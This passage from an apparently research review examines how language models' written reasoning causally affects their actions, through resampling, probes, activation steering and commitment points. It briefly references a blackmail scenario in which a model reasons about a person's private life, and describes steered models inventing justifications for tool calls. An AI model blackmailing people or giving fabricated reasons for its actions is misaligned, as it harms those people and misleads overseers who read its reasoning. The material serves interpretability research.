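The resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. At one point, the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence that follows is "However, that's speculative." This identifies a flaw in a particular idea, whereas a typical handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," could be inserted anywhere. Macar and colleagues also had an agent write insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, so that it could choose likelier text, but these were still less effective than resampled sentences.

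### Small influences that add up

A thought can steer an agent even when no single sentence in it is important. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

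They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole text, with no single turning point. The hint also changed how the model reasoned. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look at an earlier step, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

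An importance score for single sentences would largely miss such an influence. If 50 sentences each raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point, from 25% to 75% in total, their separate scores add up to only about 0.01. A single sentence that caused the whole increase would score 0.55, because the score grows roughly with the square of the shift. A shift of 1 point is also far too small to detect with 100 runs on each side.

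To detect small effects, Macar and colleagues used a different design for the job applications. For each résumé and each of four applicant names, Qwen3-8B wrote 500 reasoning texts, and they resampled only once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences into clusters and averaged the change over each cluster *C*:

effect(*C*) = average over sentences *s*ᵢ in *C* of [p(yes | text up to *s*ᵢ) − p(yes | text up to *s*ᵢ₋₁)]

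Here "yes" means the model recommends an interview. We can learn almost nothing about one sentence from a single run, but thousands of runs can give a usable average for a cluster.

When the model writes "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejects the applicant 99% of the time. The sentence predicts the decision but has very little effect on it, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the outcome. Other sentences had larger effects. On one résumé, a reminder that "the question is whether he should be interviewed", and not whether to hire him, raised the interview rate by as much as 7.5 points. On another, noting that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

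Many of the other effects are only 1 or 2 points and aren't consistent. "The candidate is John Smith" lowered the rate by 2.6 points on one résumé and raised it by 1.5 on another. Macar and colleagues say that describing an applicant as overqualified tends to lead to rejection, but their tables list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the most favourable sentences for four of the eight résumés. The context may explain this, since "maybe" could soften an earlier judgement that he is too senior. It could also be chance, since the margin of error would be about 3 points with 2,000 sentences in a cluster.

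Sentences that were more common for names associated with Black women than for names associated with White men tended to have more favourable effects (a correlation of 0.25), which matches the direction of the bias in the decisions. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared explained 77.5% of the difference in decisions. That figure doesn't come from resampling, and if some of the clusters contain sentences that merely announce the decision, it could be high even if the earlier reasoning played little part.

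### Deleting failed attempts

Feng and colleagues tested one kind of reasoning directly, namely attempts that a model starts and then abandons. They took 80 incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark where each failed attempt began and ended. They then let the model continue eight times from three versions of the text. One ended just after the failed attempt, one ended just before it, and one replaced the attempt with a short summary. The entries show how often the model reached the right answer:

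| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt deleted | Attempt summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting an attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that models don't fully "unsee" a mistake after abandoning it. For DeepSeek-R1, replacing the failed attempt with a summary helped nearly as much as deleting it, so the attempt's length or detail seems to have done more harm than the idea in it. For gpt-oss-120b's first attempts, a summary recovered very little of the accuracy gained by deletion.

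This is a real intervention, and the model continues from its own text. But using only incorrect solutions biases the result, because a passage from an incorrect solution is more likely than average to have led the model to a wrong answer, whatever the passage's label.

A hypothetical example shows how large this bias can be. A model writes a helpful passage half of the time and a harmful one otherwise. It reaches the right answer 90% of the time after the helpful passage and 10% of the time after the harmful one, so 90% of its incorrect solutions contain the harmful passage. If the model keeps the passage from an incorrect solution and continues from there, it succeeds 18% of the time. If the researcher deletes the passage and the model writes a new one, it succeeds 50% of the time. This gain of 32 points would appear even if someone had labelled passages as "failed attempts" at random.

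Feng and colleagues could remove this bias by also deleting, from the same incorrect solutions, passages of similar length that Claude had not marked as failed. If deleting a failed attempt helped more than deleting an ordinary passage, the difference would be evidence that failed attempts in particular do harm. Including correct solutions would show whether failed attempts do harm in those too.

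### From written answers to agents

Most of these experiments end with a single answer or email. An agent may think and act dozens of times, so resampling its thoughts takes correspondingly more compute. A solution of average length has 144 sentences, and resampling 100 times at each one takes over 14,000 continuations, or about 30 million tokens. For an agent, each continuation might also include tool calls and a simulated customer.

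Many environments can't return to an earlier state. A researcher can resample an agent's thought as often as she likes, but she can't undo a real refund the agent has sent or restore a website that keeps changing. She can measure only the agent's next action, unless she has a copy of the environment that she can reset.

Some training methods already restart agents partway through a task. *Let It Flow* (2025) restarts environments from intermediate points of a successful trajectory. It defines a segment as crucial if the agent succeeds significantly less often when restarted before the segment than after it. *ToolAnchor* (2026) keeps the history of a failed run, replaces one thought and its action, and lets the environment respond. These comparisons can locate an important turn, but they don't isolate the thought's effect, because the action changes too.

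How the researcher makes the comparison also matters more in a long trajectory. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a theoretical draft, gives an example of a four-step chain in which the first step does nothing and the second largely determines the outcome. The outcome of the observed run is 1, and the average outcome is 0.5 whether the researcher resamples from the first step onwards or from the second. Comparing these averages with the observed outcome makes the first step look as important as the second, because resampling from either one redraws the second step.

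Bogdan and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it compares two sets of resampled runs. In Mahale's chain, runs that keep the useless first step and runs that redraw it both average 0.5, so the step's effect is zero. Runs that keep the decisive step average 0.95, while runs that redraw it average 0.5.

Mahale also points out that if a step always comes out the same, a computed effect of zero means only that the measurement failed. The estimate is poor when only a few runs contain a different sentence, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten such runs.

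Redundant sentences cause a further problem. Suppose the agent writes both "The rules allow one change per order" and "I should mention the limit", and either is enough to produce the warning. Removing either one alone leaves the warning in place, so both score zero, even though removing both would stop the warning. Repeated resampling helps if the sentences are similar in meaning, but not if they lead to the same action through different reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle such cases.

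### Testing a thought taxonomy on an agent benchmark

A researcher could test a taxonomy like that of Li and colleagues on the retail tasks. They suggest that thinking makes agents less forthcoming, so the researcher could ask whether planning a message to the user makes the agent more likely to state a rule the user needs to know.

1. She runs the agent on every task and saves the full state at each turn. She then picks 300 turns at random from those at which the user needs to know a rule, including turns from successful runs.
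2. At each turn, she has the agent write a thought and cuts it off at a random sentence. The cut has to come before the agent settles on what to do. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about tool calls: if the thinking already commits to a concrete action, resampling from the call onwards changes nothing.
3. She lets the agent continue 100 times from the cut, as far as its next message or tool call.
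4. One labeller sorts the first new sentence of each continuation into the taxonomy without seeing the action. Another checks whether the action states the rule, without seeing the thought.

If *h* is everything up to the cut and *K* is the kind of sentence under test, the effect at that point is

P(rule stated | next sentence is *K*, *h*) − P(rule stated | next sentence is not *K*, *h*)

*h* is the same in all 100 runs, so task difficulty can't cause the difference, but anything else that sentences of this kind tend to contain still can.

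If 30 of the 100 new sentences plan a message to the user, the margin of error at a single point is about 21 percentage points. Averaging over 300 such points reduces it to just over 1 percentage point. The whole experiment takes 30,000 short continuations. She should also report how much the effects vary between turns.

If the researcher leaves out the points where the agent always or never writes a sentence of this kind, she should say so. She could insert a sentence by hand at those points, but she should first check whether inserted sentences have the same effect as the agent's own at points where both methods work. She should also report the results from inserted sentences separately.

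To connect the thought to task success, she would continue some runs to the end, with new replies from the simulated customer. She would compare all the runs that began with this kind of sentence to all those that didn't, regardless of what the agent said afterwards.

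## Is the action settled before the thought is written?

An agent's action may already be determined before the agent writes a thought, in which case resampling the thought won't change the action. For example, the kettle agent might be certain to send its warning once it has read the shop's rules and the customer's message. Its thought about the one-change rule might then only report or justify that decision.

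But an early leaning might instead work through the thought, by leading the model to write about the rule. Four experiments on the model's activations would give these results under the two explanations:

| Experiment | The thought only reports the decision | The early leaning works through the thought |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action from the activations before the thought | Succeeds | Succeeds |
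| Alter those activations and let the model write a new thought | Action changes | Action changes |
| Alter those activations but keep the old thought | Action changes | Action stays the same |
| Leave those activations alone and replace the thought | Action stays the same | Action changes |

Only the last two experiments distinguish between the explanations, but the best-known evidence for early decisions comes from the first two. A real model can also match no single column, if its leaning affects the action partly through the thought and partly directly.

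### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* reports the first two experiments. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, received requests with descriptions of the available tools, and either called a tool or didn't. On the first benchmark, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the tools can't help. The second benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that a listed tool can handle and one with requests that no listed tool fits.

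The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. It computes

P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + e^(−**w** · **x**))

where **x** is the list of activations at one layer and **w** is a list of weights learned from examples. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

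*Therefore I am. I Think* reports that the action could be predicted just before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The AUROC dipped early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one in over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in up to a fifth.

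These scores should be compared with how well a classifier could predict the tool calls from the words of the prompt alone, a baseline the paper doesn't give. Such a classifier might do very well, because a competent model calls a tool when one fits the request. For the same reason, a probe that detects only whether a tool fits will also predict the model's calls, even if the model hasn't yet decided to make them.

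*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found that probes could predict tool calls on arithmetic and factual questions. Across most layers and positions in nearly every model, its probes reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A correlation of 0.4 means that the probe is right 70% of the time, if both actions are equally common and it errs equally often on each. This is better than chance, but far too low to show that the decision is already settled.

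### Steering the decision

Steering tests whether a signal affects the action or only predicts it. The researchers behind *Therefore I am. I Think* averaged the activations before reasoning in cases with a tool call, subtracted the average for cases without one, and added the difference **v** to the model's activations **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. They tried each direction on 100 requests where the unsteered model had done the opposite. With the strongest push, and with thinking switched on, this share of the decisions flipped:

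| Model and benchmark | From tool call to none | From none to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%, but the lowest of these rates is 11%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions flipped. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't explain the effect by itself.

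The steering result doesn't show that the models had settled the action before reasoning. The researchers calculated the direction from activations before the thought, but they kept adding it while the model wrote its thought and chose its action. The steering could have changed the action at any of these stages. A cleaner test would stop steering at the first word of the thought.

Thinking also made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. On When2Call, the rates were 18% and 29% with thinking off, and 49% and 62% with it on. If the thought merely reported a decision, turning thinking on shouldn't make the decision so much easier to change. The difference suggests that steering worked partly by changing the reasoning, although a model that thinks also writes more tokens for the steering to act on.

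When steering flipped a decision, the reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the changes into six categories. They chose the same category for 58 of the 62 tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model had invented support for the call, such as a default value or a wish the user hadn't expressed. In the other five, it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. The judges were told which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to label reasoning as an excuse. When steering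 suppressed a call, the reasoning usually became longer and more hesitant.

Although the steered model's reason was bad, it may have called the volume tool because it had just written that this was the correct action. To test this, a researcher could paste the steered thought into the unsteered model. If the model then sets the volume to 100, the thought is enough to produce the call. She could also steer the model but give it the original thought, which is the third experiment in the opening table.

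### A decision that appears late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used stricter controls and found almost no sign of an early decision. Their agent, running on Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe on the model's activations predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added little or nothing beyond the text. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning, then jumped to 0.976 at the end.

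Although the early score was low, another probe at the same position identified which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition, with 51% accuracy. Guessing would give 20%, and probes trained on shuffled labels got about 29%. The model seems to have represented the kind of situation before it computed whether to speak.

One control casts doubt on the tool-calling result. When Mendi and Bent mixed examples from different sources, the early signal looked stronger, because a probe could score well by recognising an example's source. The BFCL test also mixes two sources, and nearly all the tool calls should come from one of them.

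With thinking off, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly before the first word, with an AUROC of 0.997. But this figure comes from a copy of the model that Mendi and Bent had trained to answer directly. The original model spoke at almost every opportunity when it couldn't think, which left little variation to predict. The trained copy was also about to write its decision as the next token, and a probe should be able to read that in any model. The figure therefore shows what a decision looks like when it comes straight from the prompt, but not that switching off thinking makes the model reach the same decision earlier.

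The late result is also limited because it comes from 196 short, reconstructed excerpts. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond what the words alone could explain.

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the reasoning affected the choice. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, mostly from silence to speaking, and speaking is what this model does when it doesn't think first. They attribute the 12.6-point difference to the content of the first half. Some of it may come from form instead, because half a thought, unlike filler, still looks like reasoning. Reasoning from another conversation would have been a better comparison than filler, as in the file-lock study, which took its control from another episode.

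If content explains the difference, text can influence a decision well before a probe can detect the decision. Halfway through the reasoning, the probe still performed about as well as the classifier given only the conversation.

### The word about to be written

A probe may also pick up the next word rather than the final decision. Shortly before a model writes a name, its activations have to contain whatever produces that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by looking at points where the model was about to mention a candidate that it would later reject. They trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate and one to predict the final answer.

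On an artificial reasoning task, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time in Qwen3.5-4B, and the probe for the final answer 22.1%. Chance was 23.4% and 18.6%. Subtracting chance from each gives the gap that Han and colleagues use as their main measure:

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before.

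If the kettle agent writes "I could make the swap now, but the rules allow only one change", its activations may strongly signal a swap just before the word "swap", even if it then sends a warning. A researcher who probed only for the final action might count this as a change of mind.

Han and colleagues also report a clear counterexample. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with thinking on, probes could read the final answer much more easily than the next option, beating their baselines by 62.8 and 23.0 points respectively. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually gave the model's own wrong answer, so it wasn't simply detecting the correct one. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, and an attempt to vary the model and task separately failed because some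 probes didn't train properly.

In an exploratory test on the artificial task, the researchers replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. So a signal can be easy to read and can control what the model writes next while having almost no effect on its final answer.

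### When the preference stops changing

Interrupting the agent avoids some of the problems with probes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* interrupted gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid, collecting a key to open a door on the way to a goal. Across 1,276 decisions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points in each thought, asked for an immediate move, and recorded the probabilities of left, right, up and down.

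With no reasoning, the move that the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from a random guess. The average was 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, so in this task the agent had mostly not settled its move before it started to think.

The researchers define the commitment point as the first interruption after which the preferred move never changes again:

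*k** = min{*k* : *â*ⱼ = *â*ₖ for every *j* ≥ *k*}

Here *â*ₖ is the most probable move at interruption *k*. The median commitment point, after which this move no longer changed, came 0.49 of the way through the thought. The most probable move changed an average of six times before that point.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* also identifies, in 753 decisions, the point at which the text commits to the move. The preference had settled before that point in all but one of them (99.87%), with a median lead of 523 tokens. Some of this lead comes from the strict definition of a textual commitment, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the text merely announces a finished decision. The commitment has to be a concluding sentence that names the final move, and no later sentence may name a different one. An agent that settles on "up" and then explains why "left" would fail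 doesn't count as committed until it stops discussing "left".

The agent usually began to discuss moves before its preference settled, so the discussion could have helped settle it. The agent first mentioned a move as an option 30% of the way through the thought, and only 37% of decisions had settled by then.

Corrected mistakes about the grid didn't usually explain the agent's changes of preference either. The researchers asked it simple questions as it reasoned, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the correctness of its answers changed only 14 times. Explaining these decisions only by new perceptions would leave out most of the changes.

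In other tasks, models commit to an answer at very different points. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models answering reasoning questions often settled on an answer in a single step, and that in some settings up to 87% of the reasoning tokens came after it. Where that step fell depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in arithmetic, models stably committed to the right answer near the end of their reasoning. They could often give that answer straight from the prompt but became less able to give it partway through, so a model that can produce an answer early hasn't necessarily settled on it.

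### Changing a settled preference

A commitment point can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the grid-world agent gave one move a probability above 0.9, its preference had an 8.9% chance of changing later in the same thought.

The point also describes only the recorded thought, and the model could have continued differently from there. Suppose the kettle agent would warn the customer if interrupted at any time after its fifth sentence. If the researcher has it write 100 new continuations from that sentence, 20 might still end in a swap.

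The grid-world researchers tested directly whether changing the reasoning text could change the preferred move. They paired the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move, and asked for a move immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the move from the transplanted reasoning's original decision had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the prompt's original decision. This test and the file-lock swaps are both examples of the fourth experiment in the opening table, and the result favours the explanation that the thought matters.

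The shortest transplants, which contained only the first tenth of the reasoning, are less convincing than the longest ones. At that stage, the agent's eventual move had an average probability of just 0.35 under the original prompt. Reasoning should not predict a move better under another prompt than under its own, so the pairs may have included many decisions that ended in "right", which the agent tended to favour before any reasoning. With 90% of the reasoning transplanted, the agent's top choice followed the reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs and 98.5% of matched ones, so the prompt still had some influence, but usually less than the reasoning.

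A single sentence could overturn even a strong preference. The researchers added a remark that the agent should check again and that its second choice was the correct move. When the second choice wasn't the move it eventually made, the agent switched every time if its top choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if the original probability of its eventual move was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

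The agent had to answer immediately after this sentence, so it may have copied the move the sentence had just named. If allowed to continue, it might have gone back to its earlier plan, as models often did after handwritten insertions in the blackmail experiments. The test shows that a near-certain preference can change, but not how often the change would last.

Changing activations had much less effect than changing text. The researchers changed activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer, where they could predict quite well how decisive the agent was. Adding a direction associated with another move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations in this window with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

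These weak results don't show that the model doesn't use the information in those activations. The prediction was about how decided the agent was, while the edits tried to change which move it preferred, and those may depend on different signals. Thoughts also averaged well over 1,000 tokens, and the model could still get its original plan from the parts the edits left in place.

Activation edits have worked better elsewhere. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer from models' activations. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases in one setting, and in up to 23% or 38% in others. Researchers have to test for each model and task whether a signal they can read also controls the outcome.

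### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

A developer can guarantee that an explanation doesn't affect the action by making the model write it after choosing the action. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, did this with models that drive cars and control robot arms. They imposed the order through training and prompts, so their results don't show that a model that writes its thoughts first has already chosen its action.

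The driving model scored 72.14 out of 100 on navigation commands when it reasoned first. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with unrelated, wrong text, the score fell to 11.84. Keeping the model's reasoning but reversing the directions in it gave a score of 16.80, so the model was mainly following the direction the text recommended. On a second task, drawing a path to a target, the wrong text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The same model can depend heavily on its reasoning for one kind of action and only slightly for another.

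A model trained to decide first and explain afterwards scored 74.50 on navigation, compared with 73.49 for one trained without any reasoning. Training on explanations may therefore have improved the decisions slightly, even though each explanation came too late to affect the decision it explained.

Comparing separately trained models doesn't isolate the effect of the order, but Lin and colleagues also trained one model on both orders. It scored 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it decided first. Since the weights were the same, this is better evidence that reasoning first made the commands slightly worse. A model trained on clearer, more concise examples scored 73.85 while reasoning first, which suggests that better reasoning can remove the disadvantage. A weaker version of the driving model gained about 5 points from reasoning first.

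Together, these results show why a model can decide on an action early and still be influenced by the thought it then writes. The driving model could choose a good command from the camera image alone, but when it had to write a thought first, it followed the thought, even when the thought was wrong.

### Labels after the commitment point

A label can predict an action almost perfectly even if the agent settled on the action before writing the thought. Suppose the kettle agent runs 100 times from one context. By the fifth sentence, 60 runs have settled on a warning and 40 on a swap, and nothing later changes this. The sentence "I should explain the limit to her" then appears in 54 of the warning runs and 4 of the swap runs. The agent therefore warns her in 54 of the 58 runs with the sentence (93%) and 6 of the 42 without it (14%). The sentence has no effect on whether the agent warns her,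 despite the 79-point difference in warning rates.

The problem is worse for some categories than for others. In the grid world, 68% of the sentences before the commitment point described the grid, compared with 29% of those after it. The share of sentences that worked towards a solution rose from 25% to 45%, and the share that stated conclusions rose from 1% to 12%. The changes in describing and solving were larger than position in the thought alone would explain. gpt-oss-20b assigned these labels and made some errors. In a check of 152 sentences, 78% of its "solving" labels were correct. But if other agents behave similarly, the statements that look most like reasons for an action, such as plans and conclusions, will often come too late to have caused it.

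A researcher should therefore record whether each labelled sentence comes before or after the commitment point, where the action becomes settled, and analyse the two groups separately. Interrupting the agent gives a first estimate of that point. Resampling the rest of the thought from there shows whether the action is settled or could still have changed.

A sentence after the commitment point can still matter in other ways. If the agent checks the order record and finds nothing wrong, its plan stays the same, but a problem in the record might have changed it. The sentence can also affect details that the action category ignores, such as whether an action labelled "sends a warning" explains the limit clearly or vaguely. And if the thought stays in the agent's context, it can influence a later turn, as the outdated notes did in the file-lock study.
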